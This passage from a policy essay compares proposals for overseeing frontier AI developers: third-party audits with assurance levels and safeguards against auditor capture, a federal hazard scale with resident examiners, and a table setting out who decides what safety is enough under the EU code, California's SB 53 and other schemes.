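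An audit in Illinois in 2028 may therefore be unable to rule out that the company has misled its auditor, unless the methods improve quickly. Security practices and decision-making change slowly enough for yearly audits, but Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to expire automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold, and major releases to trigger new reviews.

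The levels describe how sure an auditor is, not how safe a model is, so an auditor could be very confident that a company has followed its policy even if the policy is too weak. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company with its own policies, the relevant regulations and the industry's best practices, and let them choose their own measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's. This is an improvement, but if neither the policy nor the regulations define what is enough, two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model.

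A developer could exploit such differences. Suppose its safeguards are inadequate, and each of five auditors has an independent 10% chance of missing this. If the developer could consult all five privately and publish only the best report, it would have a 41% chance of getting at least one clean report (1 − 0.9⁵). Even a sole auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer pays and can hire someone else next year.

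To reduce this risk of capture, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want other ways of paying for audits, and an "auditor of auditors" similar to the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed would probably approve, since they preferred accredited auditors and disagreed sharply about whether unaccredited ones should be allowed to check thresholds.

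### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would shift both setting the bar and judging whether models meet it from developers to the federal government. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and check whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

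The proposal models its scale on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratories' biosafety levels for dangerous germs. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much of each radioactive material a facility holds, which inspectors can measure. Biosafety levels depend more on expert judgment about how a germ spreads, how sick it makes people and whether a treatment exists. AI's only comparable measure is computing power, which is a poor guide to danger. A hazard scale for AI would therefore look more like biosafety levels, and the agencies would have to describe the evidence that places a model at each level.

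A common objection is that government lacks the expertise to set and judge a bar for AI. The proposal would address this by combining the expertise of the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies. This is convincing for weapons, because these agencies know classified details that developers don't. It is less convincing for loss of control, a newer subject that developers can study in models nobody else has.

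Resident examiners would help close this gap, since they would watch models being built instead of waiting for a company's report. But they would also be at risk of capture, because they would spend every day with the people they supervise and might hope to work for them later. The pool of experts is small, and people already change jobs within it. Since working on their report about California's law, one contributor listed by Ziosi and colleagues has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the state office that receives reports of AI incidents. These moves aren't improper, and the last one gave the state someone who knows the subject. But an examiner who uses a published scale has less room to favor a future employer than one who relies on personal judgment.

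The proposal leaves agencies to write a sufficiency criterion, or at least to state which safeguards are enough at each level. That is not a serious fault in a plan for a law. Congress also left it to the FDA to set the 50% efficacy requirement for COVID-19 vaccines. It matters more whether a law would require someone to publish the criterion before the results.

| | Who would decide what is enough? | Who would know it before the results? |
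|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice** | The developer, subject to the Commission's later review | The developer and the Commission, with a summary for the public where necessary |
| **California's SB 53** | The developer | Everyone, if the developer puts a criterion in its framework |
| ***Certified Safe*** | A regulator, separately for each model | The developer and the regulator |
| **Assurance levels** | Auditors, using company policies, regulations and best practices | It depends on how specific those are |
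| **Hazard scale** | Federal agencies | Everyone, once the agencies publish the scale |

Of these, only the hazard scale gives the government a deadline to publish its standard, but six months looks optimistic. The FDA published its efficacy requirement about three months after the health secretary's declaration in March 2020, but it had decades of experience with vaccines and was dealing with a disease whose cases researchers could count. The agencies would have to cover weapons, hacking and loss of control at once. They could probably finish the part on hacking first, because developers already have tests that show what a model can do. For loss of control, they might have to begin by specifying how thoroughly testers must look for it.
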